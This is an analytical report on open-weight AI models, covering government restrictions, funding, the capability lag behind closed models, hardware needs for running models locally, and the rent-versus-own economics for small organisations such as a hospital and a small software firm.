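Governments can restrict the use of open-weight models as well as their production. Zhou describes two American proposals, neither of which had become law by mid-October. One would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models and from buying software that relies on them. The other would bar the Department of Defense from using models by ten named Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, and models substantially derived from theirs. A small firm with a product built on Kimi K3 would then have to replace the model before selling to these customers.

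A general ban on open-weight models would be harder to enforce. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that if the United States banned the most powerful ones, someone in another country would train and publish them anyway, because training a model close to the frontier costs little compared with serving it to the public. The estimate of about $10 million for Kimi K2.5's final training run is consistent with this, but a developer also needs the experiments and expertise behind the run, which far fewer organisations have.

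### Who pays for free weights

A company that publishes its weights can still sell subscriptions and access to the model, but competing hosts limit what it can charge. Lambert expects Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding difficulties first, perhaps as early as late 2026, and to release weaker models three to nine months later.

He also thinks these companies originally published their weights to win users, attention and feedback, so a company that already has plenty of customers has less reason to publish. Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max fits this, and it came only four months after China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly committed the country to open-source AI.

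Some funders of open-weight models do not need the models to make money. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run AI on their own machines, and it has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model in October. Such funding makes the supply of open-weight models less dependent on a few Chinese companies, though Reflection AI has yet to show that it can match them.

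Cheap open-weight models also reduce the leaders' profits, which leaves less money for the next generation of models. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. Lambert agrees that they have this effect and welcomes it.

The leaders, however, have a source of training data that followers find hard to copy. Millions of people use their coding agents for real work, and the companies can use what succeeds and fails to improve the next model. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers sends no such data back to the developer. Lambert considers learning from users' work the first clear technical area in which closed models could pull ahead.

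### When AI does the research

The leaders could also pull away by having their models do AI research. Tadepalli describes how Anthropic divided its model development work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI has taken over each one. In September 2026, the company used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

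If the 26% of work that AI leads took no human time, and every project needed the different kinds of work in fixed proportions, staff could concentrate on the other 74%. Output would then rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35, rather than 1.26. At a share of 90%, the same calculation gives a tenfold rise, so most of the potential gain lies ahead. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, so it does take some human time.

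Everyone who wrote the November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company.

Tadepalli's paper examines whether such a speed-up could sustain itself without more chips or more human researchers, and finds that AI would have to improve fast enough in two ways. It would have to take over more kinds of research task, because otherwise the remaining human work would slow the rest. It would also have to become more efficient, because otherwise the company would have to spread the same chips over more tasks.

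In each case, the question is whether doubling the total research done so far yields at least a doubling in return. For efficiency, the paper divides the yearly growth in efficiency by the yearly growth in research staff, both in logs:

efficiency return = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

A return above one means progress more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The equivalent figure for taking over tasks is 3.45, so efficiency is the likelier bottleneck. When Tadepalli varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded one in 49% of the simulations. He warns against treating this as the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because the data are too poor. The paper also leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, which could slow progress even if both returns exceed one.

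The model contains only one developer, so it does not directly show whether followers could keep up. But its number of automated researchers depends on the number of chips. A leader with ten times as many chips as a follower could run ten times as many copies of an equally efficient AI system, although duplicated effort would make the gain in speed less than tenfold.

Faster research could also widen the capability gap without lengthening the lag. If the frontier rose twice as fast as it has recently, a follower that stayed six months behind would trail by 14 ECI points instead of seven.

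Leaders could widen their advantage by keeping their best models internal. Their own researchers would still benefit from the models, while followers could not distil them and would know less about what was possible. The leaders would lose sales, so they may prefer to use a new model privately for a few months before releasing it.

So far, followers have kept pace despite having far fewer chips. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Lambert was surprised that closed models did not extend their lead between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading company makes an advance, others work out what it did, and the gap closes again.

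A model can rival the leading models on important benchmarks and still trail them in cyber capabilities. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* contrasts this with the release, ten weeks later, of Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks. Those results do not contradict Amodei's claim, which was about cyber. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

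Most of this record also comes from a time when people led almost all AI research. The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose sharply between February and August 2026, yet the best open-weight model was still only about three months behind in December. New models depend on research done months earlier, so any resulting increase in the lag might not show until 2027. The restrictions on chips and distillation could also lengthen the lag by then, which would make it hard to tell how much of the increase came from automated research.

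## What can be run on hardware a small actor owns

One gaming graphics card can run an open-weight model of about 30 billion parameters. In August 2026, the best model of that size scored almost as well on a widely used public index as open-weight models nearly 30 times its size or larger, though it does much worse on harder tests. The leading open-weight models need far more memory than any single card has. Renting a model from a hosting company is usually cheaper than buying a machine to run it, so the best reasons for a small actor to own hardware are privacy and control.

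### Fitting the weights into memory

A computer that runs a model has to keep all of its weights in memory that the processor can read quickly. The space they take up is easy to calculate:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers have usually published weights as 16-bit numbers. At that precision, a model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 GB, twice the memory of Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090.

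Quantisation shrinks the model by storing each weight less precisely. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. If a small group of weights all lie between −0.8 and 0.7, steps of 0.1 cover that range with 16 values. Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest step, so 0.237 becomes 0.2, and the file records the step size once for the whole group. At 4 bits per weight, the 32-billion-parameter model needs about 16 GB, which leaves half the card's memory free.

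Rounding makes the model slightly worse. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) puts the typical loss at one to three points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index for 4-bit versions of models that use all their parameters for every token. OpenAI avoided this loss with gpt-oss-120B by releasing it in a 4-bit format. Some users go below 4 bits. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and would need 142 GB at 4 bits, but one version stores most of the weights in about 2 bits each and the most sensitive ones in 8. This version takes up 80.8 GB and fits on a laptop with 128 GB of memory, though the loss is somewhat larger.

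Even so, the leading open-weight models are too large for a single card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter it needs about 1,400 GB of memory, as much as 44 RTX 5090s have. At $6,500 each, near the bottom of the range that American online sellers were asking in mid-September 2026, the cards alone would cost $286,000.

### How fast the model writes

To write one token, the processor has to read every weight it uses from memory. The speed limit therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver each second:

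maximum tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ data read per token

The RTX 5090's memory delivers about 1,800 GB a second, so a 16 GB model can generate at most 112 tokens a second. Apple's fastest laptop of 2026 delivers 614 GB a second, which limits the same model to 38 tokens a second. The hospital's discharge letter, with its 10,000 tokens of reasoning, would take at least a minute and a half on the card and nearly five minutes on the laptop.

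Generating a token with Llama 3 70B at 4 bits requires reading about 40 GB from memory, so a laptop with a memory bandwidth of 546 GB a second should generate at most about 14 tokens a second. Real speeds are lower; *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports 8 to 12.

Mixture-of-experts models are faster for their size, because the processor reads only the weights that each token needs. The next token may need different blocks of weights ("experts"), so all of them have to stay in memory. A dense model, by contrast, uses all its parameters every time. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* give the parameter counts from which these 4-bit figures follow:

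| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Memory needed | Read per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B (dense) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB |
| gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 59 GB | 2.6 GB |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 199 GB | 8.5 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 372 GB | 20 GB |

On a machine with enough memory for both Qwen models, the larger one could generate text faster than the smaller one. But a small actor usually runs out of memory long before speed becomes a problem. Osman, who founded a company that helps people run models on their own machines, says GLM-5.2 needs a high-end workstation or a server with eight professional graphics cards.

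Some laptops and small desktops have unified memory, which the main processor and the graphics processor share. *Your GPU Determines Your LLM*, by bhavishyapandit9, lists 128 GB for Nvidia's DGX Spark and 192 GB for Apple's Mac Studio. These machines have much more memory than a gaming card but read it more slowly. This suits mixture-of-experts models, which store many weights but read only some of them for each token. On a laptop with 128 GB, gpt-oss-120B generates 40 to 60 tokens a second, several times as fast as Llama 3 70B. That is about a quarter of the speed the formula allows, probably because other work, such as choosing experts, takes a larger share of the time when there are fewer weights to read.

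### Long documents need extra memory

A model also needs memory for its context, the text it is working on. For each token it has read, it stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. In a standard design, the space per token is

2 × layers × stored heads per layer × numbers per head × bytes per number

For each token it processes, a language model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, with 8 stored heads per layer and 128 numbers per head in each set, and normally keeps each number in 2 bytes. That makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token. A document of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 33 GB, nearly as much as the model itself at 4 bits. Many newer designs need less.

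The processor also has to read the stored context for every new token, so long documents slow the model down. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, writing speed on recent Apple laptops falls by 30–50% once the context passes about 10,000 tokens, and the larger mixture-of-experts models become barely usable beyond 64,000. The hospital could summarise a single admission on such a machine but would struggle with decades of a patient's notes, even if the model's maker advertises a million-token context.

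### How far behind a single card is

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a graphics card that then cost under $2,500, could run open-weight models as good as the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

The lag depended on the test. A late July 2025 version of Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53 on the Intelligence Index of the time, just above the 52 that OpenAI's o1 had scored on its release in December 2024, less than eight months earlier. But on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the Qwen model was still behind o1. The best model it had overtaken there was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released nine months earlier.

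Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small open-weight models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Similarly, *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag for open-weight models of all sizes was about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones.

Small models have improved a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that by April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at medium effort on the Intelligence Index. It was better than GPT-5 at multi-step tasks with tools but much worse on a test that rewards knowing facts and penalises making them up, where it scored −42 to GPT-5's −10. A model with fewer parameters has less room to store facts. This matters less for writing a discharge letter, where the facts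 are in the notes, than for answering questions from memory.

In August, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the index, one point behind GLM-5.2 and the latest DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called this "truly astonishing". GLM-5.2 had been 3.4 months behind the closed models on this index in mid-June. Qwen3.8 27B nearly matched it two months later, which suggests a lag of five or six months behind the closed models. Earlier in the year, open-weight models of any size trailed closed models by an average of four months on a different index, run by Epoch AI.

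The small model compares less well on harder tests. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its index around more difficult work, including long tasks that require software tools. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives that model a score of 20 on the new version. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, apparently on an earlier release of the same version. On the Progress Index, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* puts Qwen3.8 27B at 303 and the top model in its size class, Nanbeige4.3-33B, at 306. On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 and the frontier at 368. On this index, a buyer with one card is therefore about as far behind the best open-weight model as that model is behind the best closed one.

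In September, Mozilla found that the best model that could run on one server scored ten points below the leader on the older Intelligence Index, and the best that could run on one GPU scored 23 points below. The second figure seems to leave out Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 52 and was probably within about ten points of the leader, since Claude Fable 5 had scored 60 in June. A 23-point gap would be about right for an older model such as Gemma 4 31B, which scored 39 in April.

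### Better models for the same machine

The same hardware can run better models every year. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory both in May 2024 and two years later, but the best open-weight model it could run went from 10 to 47 on the Intelligence Index. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, over twice the pace of Moore's law. The improvement is real, but the comparison with Moore's law means little, because an index score isn't a quantity like a number of transistors, and a model that scores 20 is not twice as capable as one that scores 10.

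In mid-2026, Osman predicted that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would run on a single RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called this conservative. He also cited a study of 51 open-weight models, which found that the parameters needed for a given performance halved about every three and a half months. At that rate, going from GLM-5.2's 744 billion parameters to 32 billion would take about four and a half halvings, or 16 months, which fits his forecast.

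On the older Intelligence Index, Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 as early as August 2026. But Osman's forecast concerns capability in general, and small models still know fewer facts. The study of parameter counts also used older benchmarks and models that had not been trained as assistants, so the halving time may not hold for the work people now want done.

The RTX 5090 has become much more expensive, largely because of the memory shortage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* gives a median price of $4,299 in June 2026 and a lowest price of $5,199 at the beginning of September. By 14 September, only third-party sellers had any left online in the United States, mostly for $6,500 to $9,500. The cheapest in Germany cost over €5,200, about two and a half times Nvidia's list price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown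 past €5,000* (2026). Buying a cheaper card helps little, because graphics card prices in general rose 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026).

### Owning against renting

A host gets far more output from each chip by serving many customers at once. If 32 people use a card simultaneously, it can read the weights once and generate a token for each of them, so it does 1/32 as much reading per token. The gain stops growing when computation, or the memory needed for everyone's context, becomes the limit. A host with customers in many time zones can stay near that limit all day, while the two-person software firm's card sits idle overnight.

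Suppose the firm wants to use Qwen3.8 27B. It can rent the model for $0.50 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens, with an 80% discount on cached input, at the prices Artificial Analysis lists. Or it can buy a card for $6,500 and the rest of a computer for $1,500. The time it takes to recover the purchase is

months to break even = price of the machine ÷ (monthly rental bill − monthly running cost)

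Take two levels of use. In the first, the firm drafts text and answers customers' questions with 100 million tokens a month, a tenth of them output. In the second, it runs agents that get through 2 billion tokens a month. Agents mostly read, so only 1.3% of these tokens are output, the same ratio as in Artificial Analysis's own tests of the model, and 90% of the input is cached. The machine reads 3,000 new tokens a second, writes 60 and draws 700 watts while working, and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. (The levels of use, the cached share and the figures for the machine are assumptions.)

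| | Drafting | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rental bill per month | $75 | $350 |
| Electricity per month if the firm owns the machine | $8 | $20 |
| Time to recover $8,000 | 10 years | 2 years |

At the card's 2025 price of $2,500, the firm would break even in half the time.

The calculation assumes that rental prices stay the same. If the firm's needs don't change and the price of meeting them falls fivefold a year, each monthly bill is about 12.5% lower than the one before. All the bills then add up to about eight times the first one, or $600 for drafting and $2,800 for agents, so the firm would never recover $8,000.

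Owning looks better if the firm always wants the best model its card can run. The card will run next year's models at no extra charge, while renting those may cost as much as renting this year's. The card may also keep its value. Anyone who bought an RTX 5090 for $2,500 in August 2025 could probably have sold it for twice that a year later, though a buyer who pays $6,500 during a shortage can't count on a similar gain.

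People who favour local models sometimes compare the cost with that of a leading closed model, which overstates what the firm would save by buying the machine. At Claude Fable 5's list prices, the drafting work would cost $1,400 a month, and the machine would seem to pay for itself in six months. Nearly all of that saving comes from choosing a weaker model, which the firm can do without buying the machine.

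Many customers have chosen to rent open-weight models rather than run them on their own hardware. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that these models' share of the tokens passing through Vercel's routing service rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need a small server room, but Moonshot charges only $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for it, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

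### What ownership buys besides price

Cost is only one reason people choose open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also lists privacy, security, and the ability to inspect a model, modify it and control how it is used. Running an open-weight model on rented machines provides some of these benefits, but the customer must still send its text to hardware someone else owns.

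For the hospital, privacy is worth paying for, and the extra cost is small. Producing its 40,000 discharge letters a year, including the model's working, would cost about $1,460 a year on rented Qwen3.8 27B. A single machine of the kind the software firm considered could write them in about 2,000 hours, less than a quarter of the year. Over four years, the machine and its electricity would cost $9,100, compared with $5,800 for renting. Keeping the notes in the building therefore adds about two cents to each letter, or seven cents if the hospital also buys a spare machine in case the first one breaks.

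Mozilla notes that closed providers commonly offer customers compliance with American health-privacy rules and the option of not having their data kept. A hospital that accepts those promises may see no need for its own machine. A hospital that runs its own model has to secure it and prove compliance itself.

The hospital also benefits from having a permanent copy, because its doctors can keep using the version they tested for as long as they like. The software firm can get much of the same benefit without a powerful machine. It can store the weights on an ordinary disk and move to another host if the first one drops the model or raises its price. Even Kimi K3 takes up only about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits.

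That would not satisfy the small state, because the hosts may all be abroad. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offer GPUs. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that cheap access to a foreign service leaves a country dependent on the provider and sends national data through the provider's machines. Smaller open-weight models that run on local hardware avoid both problems.

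Nobody else could switch off a model on the state's own servers, but the state would still depend on foreign suppliers for replacement chips and might have to wait for them in a shortage. It would also have to choose between a small model it can easily afford to run and a much better one that needs a room full of equipment.

### Why deployments fail

Getting an open-weight model into regular use takes skilled work, and many teams don't manage it. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers and found that more used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), with half using both (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*). But open models reached production, meaning live use, 12 percentage points less often. The survey covers open models on rented machines as well as owned ones, so it doesn't purely measure how hard it is to run a model at home.

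Mozilla asked about 1,400 developers what made open models difficult to use:

| Challenge | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

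Mozilla concludes that the problem is tooling, meaning the software and support around a model, rather than capability. Its best evidence is that developers who had given up on open models were more likely to name operational problems than those who still used them, while both groups complained about cost and compliance about equally often. Mozilla also reports that larger companies do better at getting closed models into production but no better with open ones, which suggests that money alone doesn't solve the problem.

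Some of the 12-point difference may instead come from developers who tried an open model out of curiosity, because it was free to download, and never planned to put it into production. The survey also records what developers think went wrong, and a team that struggled with set-up may never have found out whether the model was good enough.

If operations are the main obstacle, staff will cost a small organisation more than hardware. Suppose a technician at the hospital spends two days a month looking after the model, at $50 an hour. That comes to $9,600 a year, or 24 cents a letter, which is several times the extra cost of owning two machines. It is still far less than the $3 of a doctor's time spent checking each letter, but the hospital has to find someone who can do the job.

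## The case that "good enough" capability empowers small actors

The regional hospital can draft discharge letters on its own premises for about 35 cents each, including two machines and a technician's time. If doctors sign nearly all of them unchanged, the hospital loses little by not having the best model in the world. People who think cheap AI empowers small actors generalise from cases like this. Their argument has three premises:

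1. Many valuable uses of AI have a good-enough threshold.
2. The price of passing that threshold falls until small actors can pay it.
3. What small actors gain does not shrink because others have something better.

If all three are true, small actors become more capable in absolute terms, however far ahead the leaders are.

### Which jobs have a threshold

Vinay Kuruvila, the technology chief of the dating app Tinder, thinks models such as OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable are already capable enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). His estimate doesn't show that cheap models are capable enough too. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the software company DevRev, went further, telling Gillin that open-weight models are almost as accurate as frontier models on business tasks, though his evidence is a benchmark that DevRev designed.

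Even a model that is almost as accurate may not be good enough, because a small improvement can be worth paying for. A cheap model is good enough for a job only if

value of the improvement from a better model < extra price of the better model

With rented Qwen3.8 27B, the hospital's letter costs about 4 cents. With Claude Fable 5 at list prices, it costs 62 cents if both models write the same amount. A doctor's time costs $1.50 a minute, so Fable 5 is worth the extra 58 cents if it saves the doctor about 23 seconds. If doctors spend two minutes reading every letter whichever model wrote it, Fable 5 saves no time. But suppose one in twenty of Qwen's drafts needs ten minutes of rewriting and Fable 5's drafts never do. Fable 5 then saves an average of 30 seconds a letter and, privacy aside, the hospital should pay for it.

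This is a serious objection to the first premise. People cost so much more than tokens that the best model can pay for itself even on routine work. The objection is weaker where wages are low. In a clinic where the person checking the letters earns $5 an hour, Fable 5 would have to save seven minutes a letter to pay for itself. The objection will also weaken as prices fall, since the hospital will eventually be able to buy Fable 5's present quality for a few cents.

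The threshold also depends on how closely people supervise the work. A programmer who reads every line can use a fairly weak model and correct its mistakes, but one who leaves an agent running overnight needs a much better model to write the same program.

The prices users pay give a rough idea of where the thresholds are low. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic through the marketplace OpenRouter. The median price across types of work was $0.73 per million tokens. Users paid less for translation, legal work and trivia, and more for health, finance and academic work. They may pay more for health because mistakes there are serious. If so, a model good enough for a hospital's letters may not be good enough for its medical questions.

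The same study has some evidence that the level of capability users need can stay the same. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month, a much higher share than among people who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "glass slipper" effect. They think these models were the first to do certain jobs properly, and that people who used them for those jobs had little reason to switch when better models appeared.

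Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, found in a larger set of OpenRouter data that only about 5% of accounts that tried a model were active on it in the twelfth week. The figure was almost the same for open-weight and closed models. The glass slipper therefore describes a minority of users, and they may have stayed because switching is a nuisance rather than because the model crossed a threshold.

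### What buyers do

In August 2026, open-weight models held eight of the top ten places by token volume on OpenRouter, according to Mozilla, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. Large firms also send routine work to these models. AT&T, the American telecoms company, processes about 45 billion tokens a day. It runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims for 70% within a year, 机器之心 reports. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks.

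Open-weight models account for a much smaller share of spending than of usage. Borri and colleagues give both shares for OpenRouter. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) give them for Vercel's routing service. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) covers American businesses, and 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026) reports Menlo's figures.

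| Buyers | Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter customers | April | 48% | 15% | Borri and colleagues |
| Vercel customers | June | 29% | Under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel customers | July | 36% | Nearly 9% | Vercel |
| Vercel customers | August | 56% | 14% | Vaughan-Nichols |
| American businesses | September | 19% | 4% | 岳 |

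The two-person software firm can produce the same pattern by itself. Suppose it uses 100 million tokens a month, a tenth of them output, and sends the easiest 90% of its work to Qwen3.8 27B and the rest to Claude Fable 5. It pays about $208, compared with $1,400 if it used Fable 5 for everything. The open-weight model handles 90% of the tokens but accounts for a third of the bill.

Open-weight models may therefore do a lot of good even with a small share of spending, because the good-enough argument predicts that buyers will pay less and less for the same work. But the cheap tokens aren't necessarily worth as much as the expensive ones, since the firm's hardest 10% may include the features that win it customers.

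Routed traffic also shows only part of the market. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens. Its customers are probably more technical than most, and its data leave out people who buy directly from a developer, such as ChatGPT subscribers, and organisations that run models on their own machines.

Token counts are also a poor measure of work done. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) notes that Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens on a set of tests, compared with 63 million for the median model. If users switch to a wordier open-weight model, the open-weight share rises even though they get no more done. Heavy users can also dominate the totals. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that business users at the 99th percentile spent 281 times as much as the median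 user. Small actors could all change their habits without much effect on the token shares.

Outside the routing services, businesses have moved more slowly. In August, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reported that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large companies, although they were more popular in heavily regulated industries. The data company Databricks has since reported faster change. The open-weight share of business tokens in its index rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to Blake.

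Splitting work by difficulty may also be less common than executives' accounts suggest. Borri and colleagues found that only 36% of the applications on OpenRouter used more than one model in April 2026. A company could still split work this way by running several applications, each with a different model.

### Demand for the best closed models

Customers still use the leading companies' models. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Their weekly volume still grew almost fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion.

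Their share of the money may even be growing. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 69% of business AI spending, up from 50% a year earlier. Over the same year, open-weight models fell from 6% to 4% of American businesses' spending on models, although their share of tokens rose from 11% to 19%. Menlo's explanation is that the average price of an open-weight token fell by about two thirds. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in finding that buyers prefer the leaders.

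The leaders' advantage is clearest in professional work, where Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, the largest such gap on any benchmark that Mozilla compared. Although the lead shows that Fable 5 is better, Kimi K3 may still be good enough, because graders comparing two reports must pick one even if a client would accept both. But when a consultant bids against someone who uses Fable 5, that preference may decide who gets the job.

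### Whether a low price is enough

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen fast enough that small actors can afford many uses. Taboga argues, however, that customers buy a working service, and the model is only one part of it. They also need software to manage the model's steps, connections to their own data, fast and reliable machines, and a contract that sets out who is liable when something goes wrong. A developer that publishes weights provides none of this, and Taboga thinks only a small share of AI buyers have the staff and equipment to turn weights into a service.

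Small actors can get some of these things without building them. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026), a user kept Anthropic's coding software but had a routing service send the requests to Kimi K3. The new model seemed slow at first, but within an hour the user had stopped noticing the change. The session cost $7.18. The same number of tokens would have cost about $12 with Claude Opus 4.8 or $24 with Claude Fable 5, although those models might have used more or fewer. The user still preferred Opus for hard decisions. One person's session is weak evidence about quality, but it shows that a small firm can change the model without replacing the software around it.

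A hospital can't solve its liability problem so easily. Taboga counts healthcare providers among the customers for whom assurance matters more than capability, because they need documented data handling and a supplier they can hold responsible. Suppose documenting and auditing the hospital's system costs $20,000 a year. At 40,000 letters a year, that adds 50 cents per letter, which is more than the machines and the technician cost together. A clinic with 4,000 letters would pay $5 per letter. Cheaper tokens don't reduce this cost, which is highest per letter for the smallest organisations.

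Some organisations may be able to use AI only if a good-enough model can run on their own premises. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, notes that healthcare organisations often cannot send data to an outside service. Falconer works for a software vendor, but Kulp's finding about regulated industries is consistent with that claim.

The software firm can benefit from lower prices without using open weights. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at the publication's conference credited cheaper models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as open models, with helping businesses control their costs.

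Even so, many buyers spend more than they planned. Tinder's projected annual AI bill rose from $1 million in January to $10 million in July. EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which 59% of executives said that AI spending was significantly above expectations or budget. The overruns suggest that companies find more uses for AI as they go, which may mean that their standard for "good enough" is rising.

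### When expectations rise

If a model saves a hospital's doctors an hour a day, it still saves them that hour after a richer hospital buys a better model. The gain is less secure when others decide what counts as adequate work, because customers, regulators and rivals may all raise the standard as the best models improve.

Lambert thinks open-weight models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. In February 2026 he expected open-weight models to stay six to nine months behind, and he was still paying for the best models himself. He also pointed out that the cost of a task falls dramatically once an open-weight model can do it, and that many users set one up and never replace it. His view is compatible with small actors becoming more capable every year. It weakens the good-enough argument mainly if the new tasks change what people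 expect from those who do the old ones.

How much of a problem depends on how fast expectations follow the frontier. A small actor can keep up with a rising threshold if

time before people expect a new capability > lag + time to adopt the model

Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about five months behind the frontier by the time the hospital had tested it. The hospital can keep up if doctors, patients and regulators take more than five months to start expecting what the best new model can do. Regulators rarely raise their expectations that quickly, but a software customer who has just seen a rival's demonstration might.

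The level of AI capability the hospital needs for discharge letters looks nearly fixed. A letter has to be accurate and clear, and a doctor takes responsibility for it. Regulators might one day also require a version in the patient's own language, but translation is already among the cheaper uses of AI.

The threshold for checking prescriptions for dangerous mistakes, by contrast, can rise. Suppose the hospital makes 1,000 such mistakes a year, and its cheap model catches 900 while the best model catches 950. The cheap model is very useful, but the 50 extra mistakes it misses matter too much to call it good enough. If most hospitals bought the better model, regulators could make its performance the minimum. The cheap model would still help patients as much as before, but the hospital could lose that help if regulators banned the model before the hospital could afford a replacement. One hospital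 can therefore have a fixed threshold for some jobs and a rising one for others.

The software firm's threshold is more likely to rise. This year, hotels may be happy with a booking system that answers guests' emails. If a rival firm uses the best closed model to offer an agent that also rebooks guests after a cancelled flight, hotels may soon expect that too. The firm can rent the same closed model for rebooking instead of waiting for an open-weight model that can do it, as long as hotels pay enough to cover the cost. It can keep using a cheap model for the emails.

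Competition can still take away the firm's profit. If all makers of booking systems cut their costs with the same cheap models, they will probably have to lower their prices, and the hotels will keep most of the saving. Many hotels are small businesses themselves, so cheap models would still have empowered small actors as users, even if this seller got no richer.

Taboga's historical comparison suggests that small and large firms could both gain. Free web-server software helped make the commercial internet possible, and cheaper components made new products less expensive to build. People who used the free software benefited even as Amazon and Microsoft built profitable cloud services around open-source software.

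Usage data cannot show whether cheap AI is having the same effect, because they record what customers buy, not what they produce with it. A better test would compare output per worker at small firms that adopted cheap models early with that at similar firms that did not. It would also count new businesses, since some of the people cheap models help most may not have had a firm before.

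## Whether the capability gap closes depends on how capability is valued

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that a developer that spends the same amount on training AI models every year will eventually come close to the capability of one that triples its spending every year, because each further increase in computation improves a model less than the last. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the same three researchers, found in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the argument works for some measures of capability but not others, even when the measures describe the same models.

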